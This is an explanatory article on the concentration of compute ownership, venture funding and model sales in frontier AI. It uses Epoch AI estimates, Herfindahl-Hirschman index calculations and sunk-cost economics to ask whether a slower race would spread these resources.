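# Concentration of capital and compute in frontier AI, and whether a slower race would spread them

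## What do concentration and deconcentration mean in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models, which takes enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American technology companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When a few firms hold most of a resource like this, economists call it concentration. Deconcentration is a fall in the largest firms' share.

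Concentration in frontier AI can mean that a few firms have most of the chips, most of the investment or most of the customers, and these need not be the same firms. Deconcentration means that chips, investment or customers become more widely spread. Whether a slower race to build the best models would do this depends on which of the three is meant, and on what "slower" means.

### The supply chain

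An AI product reaches its user through a chain of industries. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

The supply of computing power starts with chip designers. Nvidia, the largest, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, and pays other companies to make them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all such chips. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the memory. Packaging, the last step, joins memory and processor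 into a working unit.

Infrastructure means data centres, which supply thousands of these chips with power, cooling and fast connections, and the cloud companies that rent out the capacity. The largest cloud and data-centre companies, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave rent out AI chips and little else. Model developers use this capacity and large amounts of data to build general-purpose models. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, let people use the models.

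Some companies work in nearly every layer. Frost and colleagues found that the big listed American AI firms each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions because they lead in models but have little presence of their own in chips or cloud.

### What compute does, and whose it is

To train a model, a computer works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Inference is the running of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Developers also use compute for research, meaning the experiments that come before a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs for released models took about $500 million of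 the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but in all three cases most of the money went to something other than final runs.

Inference takes a large part of the rest. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI put Anthropic's research and training that year at $4.1 billion and its inference at $2.7 billion.

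Chips differ in speed, so analysts compare them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times that speed, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million H100e. Real performance can differ from the rating.

Chip ownership and chip use differ widely in frontier AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, possibly more than any other developer, but owned very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e. Its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, probably used only about 1.6 million (plausible range 1.0 to 2.5 million), because Google rents much of its capacity to outside customers and uses some of the rest for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so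 an ownership table shows almost nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic.

In 2026, the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The data centre held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal transferred the use of those chips from one frontier developer to another without changing who owned them.

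It is also debatable whose compute is being used when Microsoft, Amazon or Google runs OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers. The developer may earn money from that compute without being able to move it to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), how this compute is counted changes the two developers' totals by roughly 10% to 25%.

An AI company that rents its compute depends on suppliers whose interests may conflict with its own. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers that are also competitors, investors and customers, and warns that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Anthropic has begun to set up data centres under its own programme, but partners will secure the sites and the power, and Anthropic will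 still lease the compute. It also cannot easily stop renting, because by November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

### Measuring concentration

In a hypothetical world with 100 identical AI chips, Company A owns 40, B owns 30, C owns 20 and D owns 10.

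The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few firms. Here the top two hold 70%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. For the four companies that gives 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the guidelines American antitrust agencies use to judge mergers, classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3.

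One measure can change while the other stays the same. If C and D merged, the top two would still hold 70%, but the HHI would rise from 3,000 to 3,400.

Either measure can describe a stock, meaning everything installed so far, or a flow, meaning what firms buy in a given year. Suppose the four companies buy five new chips each. The flow's HHI is 2,500, the lowest possible with four buyers. The companies now hold 45, 35, 25 and 15 chips, so the stock's HHI falls only from 3,000 to 2,847. Annual purchases can therefore be much more evenly spread than total holdings. The size of the stock also depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on the installation delay.

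With real data, the choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, based on traffic from a single platform that routes requests to many developers. Counting the number of models each developer released gave about 490. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculated an HHI of 2,086 for early 2026 from market shares in language-model services.

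The figure of 2,086 is above the agencies' 1,800 line, but *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* labels it moderately concentrated, which fits the looser thresholds in force from 2010 to 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives only about 540 for computing hardware because it counts business relationships and ignores their size. Weighting them by revenue would probably give a higher number.

A high score does not prove that firms are abusing their position, since a firm can gain market share by being better than its rivals. For some purposes, counting competitors also works better than calculating an index. The American agencies may count significant competitors when shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates the leaders from everyone else. Frontier development fits that description fairly well.

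### Three things that can spread

"Deconcentration" can mean that ownership of the hardware spreads, that more firms become able to build leading models, or that the models' capabilities reach more users. The last is better called diffusion, because it can happen while the largest firms keep their entire share.

We can use the four companies to show how the outcomes can differ. Suppose A runs a frontier laboratory on its own chips, a start-up rents 20 chips from B to train the only other frontier model, and a million people use the two models.

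- Ownership spreads if A sells 15 chips to D and rents them back. The same laboratory runs the same work on the same machines.
- The number of frontier developers rises if B takes 10 chips off its advertising business and rents them to a second start-up, which trains a competitive model and wins customers from the other two. B owns what it owned before.
- Use widens if the first start-up learns to run its model at a tenth of the cost and cuts its price, bringing in nine million new users.

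| | HHI of chip ownership | Frontier developers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 2 | 1 million |
| A sells chips to D and rents them back | 2,550 | 2 | 1 million |
| B rents chips to a second start-up | 3,000 | 3 | 1 million |
| The first start-up cuts its price | 3,000 | 2 | 10 million |

The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. If the start-up published its trained model for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model) and then went out of business, use might grow many times over while the number of frontier developers fell to one.

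Real figures show a similar divergence, with sales of models becoming less concentrated while ownership of chips became more so. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI for language-model services fell by more than half between early 2023 and early 2026. Over roughly the later part of that period, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71%. The comparison is loose because the two series come from different sources and cover different dates.

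Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction in *Democratising AI* between four meanings of "democratisation": wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over its governance. They argued that these goals sometimes conflict. For example, giving the public more control over governance would reduce developers' access to a dangerous model if the public wanted tight limits on it. Progress on any one goal is therefore not automatically good, and the same is true of deconcentration.

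### What a slower race would be

The "race" is the contest in which rival developers keep raising their spending to stay ahead of one another or avoid falling behind. It can include many firms. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Competition had pushed prices so low that some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. The article warned that the rising fixed cost of training could still leave only a few firms in the market.

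Such a race can slow in spending, compute or the capability of its models. Each of these can keep rising even as its growth rate falls. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI illustrates the company's own forecast with a figure of 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If OpenAI reached that figure, its annual growth would have slowed to about 2.5 times, but it would be adding about 7 gigawatts in 2027 alone, compared with 1.3 in 2025.

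Growth in compute can slow without any cut in spending. In the example of the 100 chips, buyers might spend enough to add 200 in the first year and then spend the same sum every year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the installed stock, measured in units of the original chip, grows from 100 to 300, then 560, then 898. Its annual growth rate falls from 200% to 87% and then to 60%.

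Capability does not exactly follow capital or compute. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Developers could keep training better models with a fixed number of chips, or spend more and see little improvement.

It also matters whose growth slows. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80%. Having absorbed most of the supply, they could then grow little faster than the industry, so their race for compute would slow. Neither company's compute spending showed signs of slowing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

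Slower buying also affects ownership directly, because adding fewer chips to the stock tends to preserve the existing pattern, while a boom can change it quickly. When the four companies bought 20 chips in equal parts, the HHI of the stock fell to 2,847. Had they bought 200 in equal parts, tripling the stock as happened in the real world in 2025, it would have fallen to 2,556. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% to 71%, so they must have acquired more than 71% of the chips added in between, leaving aside any that went out of service. If everyone's purchases shrank in proportion, the hyperscalers' share would keep rising, but more slowly. It would fall only if other firms acquired a larger share of the new chips than they hold of the old ones, or if the hyperscalers sold some of theirs.

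## How concentrated are AI compute and investment now?

### Ownership of compute

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. No public register lists the owners of the world's AI chips, so Epoch first estimated how many chips each maker had sold, mostly from the makers' revenue and reports of average prices. It then estimated how many went to each buyer, using Nvidia's statements to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

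Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents in existence, so the concentration of compute depends mostly on who its customers are. Nvidia often tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but that group apparently excluded Meta for most of 2025, and it included Meta in the quarter ending in January 2026. Analysts' estimates for individual companies are also old, mostly from 2024 or early 2025. To reconcile this evidence, Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%.

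These shares add up to a little under 60%, well short of 71%. Most of the difference comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI credits entirely to those two companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone amount to almost 4 million H100e (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), or about 20 of the 71 percentage points. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its Nvidia figures as the most reliable and its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least.

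The table gives each company's capex and approximate holdings. Microsoft's holding is 71% of 20 million minus the other four companies' holdings.

| Company | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of all compute sold | Capex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | $90 billion |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | $110 billion |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% | more than $110 billion |
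| Meta | 2.3 million | 11–12% | $72 billion |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | $35 billion |

On these figures, the HHI of compute ownership is between about 1,200 and 1,400. The five companies contribute about 1,230, and no other owner is large enough to add much. This range is below the 1,800 threshold that US antitrust agencies use for a highly concentrated market, and is equivalent to about eight owners of equal size. But a developer who wants to rent chips has fewer choices than that, because Meta has no cloud business and Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep part of their compute for themselves.

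"Ownership" is also a loose term in these estimates. Epoch AI may credit a technology company with a whole data centre even when outside investors own part of it, as they do with some of xAI's. But hyperscalers also rent some chips from companies outside the group, Microsoft from smaller clouds and Meta from CoreWeave, so the five can use some compute that is not counted in the 71%.

The rise in the hyperscalers' share is better established than its exact level. Epoch AI's newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024, while its other version shows a rise from 63% to 71%. Both show an increase of seven or eight points. Epoch AI starts the comparison in 2024 because it has tracked TPUs only since 2023, and stops at the end of 2025 because its figures for early 2026 were not final.

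There is some evidence that the rise had stopped by then. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter to 53%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

- Nvidia: 2.96 million H100e
- Google: 976,000
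- AMD: 226,000
- Amazon: 221,000
- Huawei: 132,000

If the hyperscalers took 53% of the Nvidia chips and all of Google's and Amazon's, they acquired between 61% and 66% of the total, depending on how many AMD chips they bought. That is less than the 71% they already held, so buying at this rate would slowly reduce their share of the stock. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers one quarter and combines data for slightly different months. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers, so they probably received somewhat more than 53% of Nvidia's chips.

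### Capital expenditure

Capex is a poor guide to who has the compute, though it is easier to observe than chip ownership because the companies publish it. Google owned the most compute in 2025 but ranked third in capex, behind Amazon and Microsoft. One likely reason is that most of its compute is TPUs, on which it spent only about $12–13 billion that year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The data centres that house the TPUs cost several times more.

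The totals also cover different things. A large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle leases its data centres and spends the "vast majority" of its capex on computing equipment, so a dollar of Oracle's capex probably buys more chips than a dollar of Amazon's. None of the five reports how much of its spending is for AI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that purchases from Nvidia reached about 30% of capex at Microsoft and Meta in 2024.

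Oracle recently joined the largest spenders. Its capex was about $7 billion in 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. So a company can still join them, at least if it already has a large business and can borrow against it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that hyperscalers' combined capex had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

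Growth has been about 70% a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI noted that the hyperscalers expected a similar rate for the year. It forecast that AI capex by all companies would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year.

### Chip makers and countries

Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. According to Voronoi's shipment figures, Nvidia accounted for about 66% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Google for 22%. AMD, Amazon and Huawei each accounted for 5% or less. The HHI for these five suppliers is about 4,800.

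Even this understates Nvidia's position with outside buyers, because Google and Amazon have mostly installed their chips in their own data centres. Among the three suppliers that sell chips to other companies (Nvidia, AMD and Huawei), Nvidia shipped 89% of the computing power. That share could fall if Google's TPUs become widely available. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, plans to begin selling them to customers such as Anthropic.

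Manufacturing is even more concentrated, because TSMC makes nearly all of these chips for competing designers. Three companies supply most of the memory market. A market split equally among three firms has an HHI of 3,333, and any unequal split among them gives a higher one.

Countries' shares of AI compute differ across design, manufacturing and ownership. American companies designed about 97% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and a Taiwanese company manufactured most of it. The five hyperscalers and xAI, all American, owned about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and that their share had fallen over time.

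The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024. But 100,000 H100s would add only half a percentage point to China's share of a 20-million total, and closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions. Rented computing is harder to judge. The country estimates also count machines by their owner's home country, wherever the machines are. Because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, the estimates don't show which governments have AI data centres on their own territory.

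### Use by frontier developers

The companies that train frontier models use a minority of the world's AI compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five of these companies that it considers the largest users, covering research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
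| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI rests on unusually direct evidence, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it used, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling and looked up how much power each type draws in its server. This works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from market rental prices and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

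The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is a rival, not a neutral source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several reasons why the capacity and spending ratios could differ, such as Anthropic's cheaper chips or a build-up late in the year. It also has a lower bound from a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100e.

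For both Google and Meta, the top of the range is more than double the bottom, mainly because it is uncertain how each company divides its chips between its frontier lab and everything else.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the 20 million sold. Chips already running are a better comparison, because a chip can't be used until it is installed. The five used 38% of the running chips if installation takes one quarter (16 million running), or 51% if it takes two (12 million).

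Epoch AI's statement that the five use less than half of the world's compute therefore depends on hardware being installed fairly quickly. CoreWeave's experience supports that assumption, since it reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and of only weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which would make the real delay longer.

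The rest of the compute has many uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. Google and Meta run large models that choose which ads and posts people see. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and users of AI in fields such as biology and robotics probably use much of what remains.

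Compute use is more dispersed than ownership. OpenAI, which had the highest median estimate, used about 11% of running compute, while Google owned about a quarter of the compute sold. But OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world total, so its share was rising. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a larger share over the next few years.

### Venture funding

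Investment in AI start-ups is concentrated in very few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43% of all the money start-ups raised worldwide, according to Crunchbase data reported in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Most of the $217 billion came from two funding rounds, OpenAI's at $122 billion, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records*, and one by Anthropic at $65 billion.

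The two companies' share depends on how funding is counted. KPMG (2026) put the world total for the same six months at $560.4 billion instead of $510 billion, which would lower their share to 39%. PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey of American venture capital, notes that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion. Excluding that sum lowers the share from 43% to 41%. On any of these counts, the two companies received about two-fifths of the world's venture funding.

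According to PitchBook and NVCA, US start-ups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, and AI companies received 86% of it. The share of money raised in deals of less than $100 million fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026.

Smaller deals received about as much money as before, but their share fell because the largest deals received far more. Deals under $100 million brought in $51.4 billion in those six months. Their share of the 2025 total works out to about $106 billion, or $53 billion per half-year. The number of deals did not fall either. PitchBook and NVCA counted about 9,600 in the half-year, compared with about 16,300 in all of 2025, and expected a record number of companies to raise venture money for the first time in 2026.

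*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that total funding worldwide rose over the first nine months while the number of deals fell. In the second quarter, the Americas received $150 billion, Asia $50.8 billion and Europe $25.6 billion (KPMG, *Venture Pulse Q2'26*, 2026). The Americas' share of the three-region total was 66%, or 53% without Anthropic's round.

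Shares of new funding can change quickly because one or two rounds can dominate a quarter. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), the largest rounds in the third quarter of 2026 went to the data company Databricks and the young AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, which raised $5 billion each, rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic. Total funding fell by 25% from the previous quarter, to $159 billion, but a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. Together these 27 companies received only about a third of the money. Half of all the capital went to companies founded since 2022.

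The third quarter is thus a small example of money spreading out as the total fell, but it doesn't show that more companies can now compete at the frontier. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, ten times what Safe Superintelligence raised in its round. The totals that companies have raised over the years are also still very uneven. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA. The next-highest total among the most valuable American start-ups was $27.1 billion, raised by Waymo, the driverless-car company.

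Venture fundraising is also concentrated. PitchBook and NVCA found that five firms raised 73.1% of the money that American venture funds collected from their investors in the first quarter of 2026.

Venture funding and capex overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. When Anthropic raises money and uses it to pay Amazon for computing, Amazon can use the payment to buy more chips. The same dollar then counts as both venture funding for a developer and capex by a hyperscaler.

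### Model sales

Sales of AI models are the main exception to growing concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calculated the HHI of language-model services at five dates:

| Date | HHI |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 |
| Mid-2024 | 2,650 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 |

The four largest sellers' combined share of model sales fell from about 95% to 81% over the three years. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. If the DeepSeek figure is right, the company had a larger share of model sales than all Chinese companies together had of the world's AI compute.

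These shares are rough, and the figure of 2,086 is much less reliable than its four digits suggest. The study's data consist of list prices for 318 models, records of how developers trained their models, and 62 past prices. None of this shows how much each developer sold, so the market shares are estimates based on indirect indicators. It is also unclear whose sale to count when a cloud company runs another developer's model for a customer. The direction of the change is plausible, because OpenAI had few rivals in early 2023 and many by 2026.

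OpenAI's decline accounts for the whole fall in the index. Its 65% share contributed 4,225 points in early 2023 (65²), and its 34% share contributed 1,156 in early 2026, a drop of 3,069. The index fell by only 2,472 because the contribution from OpenAI's growing rivals rose from about 330 points to 930. The market went from a near-monopoly to several large sellers rather than many small ones.

The index has also been falling more slowly, by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and 204 in the third. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated at every date in the series, and at the latest pace the index would take almost another year and a half to fall below that threshold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to step in, but this conclusion relies on the outdated label "moderately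 concentrated".

The index may not keep falling. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Most of this growth came too late to affect the study's last figure. If Anthropic took customers mainly from OpenAI, the two may have become more equal, which would lower the index. If it took them from smaller developers, or if the two leaders captured most of the market's growth, the index would have risen again.

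Between early 2024 and early 2026, the HHI of model sales fell by about a third, while the hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose by about eight percentage points. Both can happen at once because most of the developers competing for customers do not own their chips. When Anthropic wins business from OpenAI, sales become more evenly spread, but Anthropic needs more compute, most of which it gets from Amazon and Google. Model sales also started out much more concentrated than ownership of compute. Even after three years of decline, their HHI was still higher than the 1,200 to 1,400 for compute ownership.

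## Why does frontier AI draw so much capital into so few firms?

The cost of developing a frontier model limits how many companies can make one. A growing market can support more developers, but the cost of staying at the frontier has grown along with it. Developers win customers by outspending one another, and some expect the leader to take most of the eventual profit.

### Fixed costs, scope, talent and data

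A developer has to pay to train a model before the model has any customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide this spending into pre-training on general data and fine-tuning for a particular use. Pre-training costs far more. Both are fixed costs, the same for a thousand users as for a billion. Running the model adds a small variable cost for each answer.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per answer to run. A developer that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents per answer. At 100 billion answers, the average falls to 2 cents, and the smaller developer would lose money if it charged that little.

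General-purpose models also have economies of scope, meaning one company can serve several markets more cheaply than several specialists could. The same model can correct a manuscript, plan a holiday and find errors in a program. Once a developer has paid for pre-training, it can enter another market for little more than the cost of fine-tuning, whereas a specialist must recover the whole cost of its model from one market.

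Skilled researchers are scarce, and they prefer employers with plenty of compute. Korinek and Vipra note that a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire people away from leading firms. Training new researchers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Good public text is also running short, and many website owners now block the programs that collect it. That helps companies with their own data, such as Google with YouTube and Meta with Facebook and Instagram. Developers can replace some human text with data that models generate, but this takes compute, so it mostly helps companies that have a lot of compute.

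User feedback is probably a weaker force. A popular product collects more data, which can improve the model and attract more users. But one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, unlike on a social network, and Korinek and Vipra judge that user data is not the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that user data matters even less now, because developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. Progress then depends more on good problems than on having many users. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again when models learn practical work that no one can simulate well.

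### One leader, then sixteen rivals

Vipra and Korinek first analysed this market in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the market for generative AI. Vipra and Korinek found a strong tendency towards concentration and forces pointing towards natural monopoly. They expected one or a few producers to supply the leading models, and suggested that governments might have to regulate these producers like public utilities.

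According to a paper revised in November 2024, 16 developers had by then made models better than the original GPT-4. The leading models had also become close substitutes. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months.

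One of the new rivals, Elon Musk's xAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people can spend as much as Musk, so xAI's rise is better evidence that a firm with enough money can enter the market than that entry is easy.

The revised paper describes fierce competition, but Korinek and Vipra kept their analysis of costs. They pointed out that online platforms in the early 2000s also went through years of loss-making competition before one or a few survivors took over each market. A market of a given size can support fewer developers as frontier models become more expensive, but the market also grows as the models become more capable. They considered it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

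### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In the example above, one developer can supply 100 billion answers for $2 billion. If two developers each build a model and split the customers, the same answers cost $3 billion. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that machine learning has this cost structure.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the size of the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. If customers wanted a trillion answers, one developer would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion between them, so a second model would add only 9% to the total cost. They cite speculation that GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train. That looks affordable compared with OpenAI's inference cost of perhaps $5 billion and its expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

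But final training runs are only a small part of the fixed cost. Research and training together took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or roughly $8 billion of its cloud bill. After paying a similar amount for inference, the company would have had about $5 billion of revenue left to cover that $8 billion, before paying any salaries. Fast-growing revenue could close such a gap, so AI isn't necessarily a natural monopoly, but the figures suggest that fixed costs are still large compared with the market.

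### Sunk costs and the number of firms

The economist John Sutton gave a well-known answer to Korinek and Vipra's question about whether costs or markets grow faster. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) combines theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries to explain how industries become concentrated. His theory concerns sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Firms choose how much to spend on endogenous sunk costs, such as research or advertising, to make customers prefer their products.

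Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, set out the simplest version of the theory. Suppose N equal firms share a market with total sales of S, so each sells S/N. More rivals mean lower prices, and in this version each firm keeps 1/N of its sales after paying its running costs. It therefore earns S/N² before its sunk cost, F. New firms enter until these earnings only just cover F:

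S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

With sales of $100 billion and a sunk cost of $1 billion, the market supports 10 firms. Each sells $10 billion of goods and keeps 10%, or $1 billion. The table shows what happens when the market quadruples.

| Total sales (S) | Sunk cost per firm (F) | Firms (N) | Sales per firm | Margin before sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | 10% |
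| $400 billion | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion | 5% |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | $40 billion | 10% |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | $80 billion | 20% |

If the sunk cost is exogenous, so that it stays fixed as the market grows, a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. If firms raise their sunk spending in proportion to the market, the number of firms stays the same, and if they raise it faster, the number falls.

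Firms have a reason to raise F as the market grows, because a better product wins more sales in a large market than in a small one. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, firms begin to compete on quality once the market reaches about 1,000 units, when it supports about three firms. A market ten times larger would support ten firms if the sunk cost were fixed, but their equations give between two and three when firms compete on quality. Customers still benefit, because quality rises faster than price.

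*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews research on the "bounds approach", which looks for the lowest level of concentration an industry can sustain. Mergers or luck can push concentration above that minimum, so the theory does not predict an exact number of firms.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier models has roughly tripled each year. If F grows at that rate, the market must also triple each year to support the same number of developers. If the market only doubled each year, the number would fall by almost a fifth annually. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than threefold a year, so it is plausible that the number of developers could hold steady. If F stopped rising, a growing market would support more developers.

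### Which AI costs are endogenous?

The cost of reaching a level that other developers have already reached is mostly outside a developer's control, because it depends on the current state of chips and algorithms. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's V3 model, which far outperformed the original GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Even so, a cost of this size would exclude few companies.

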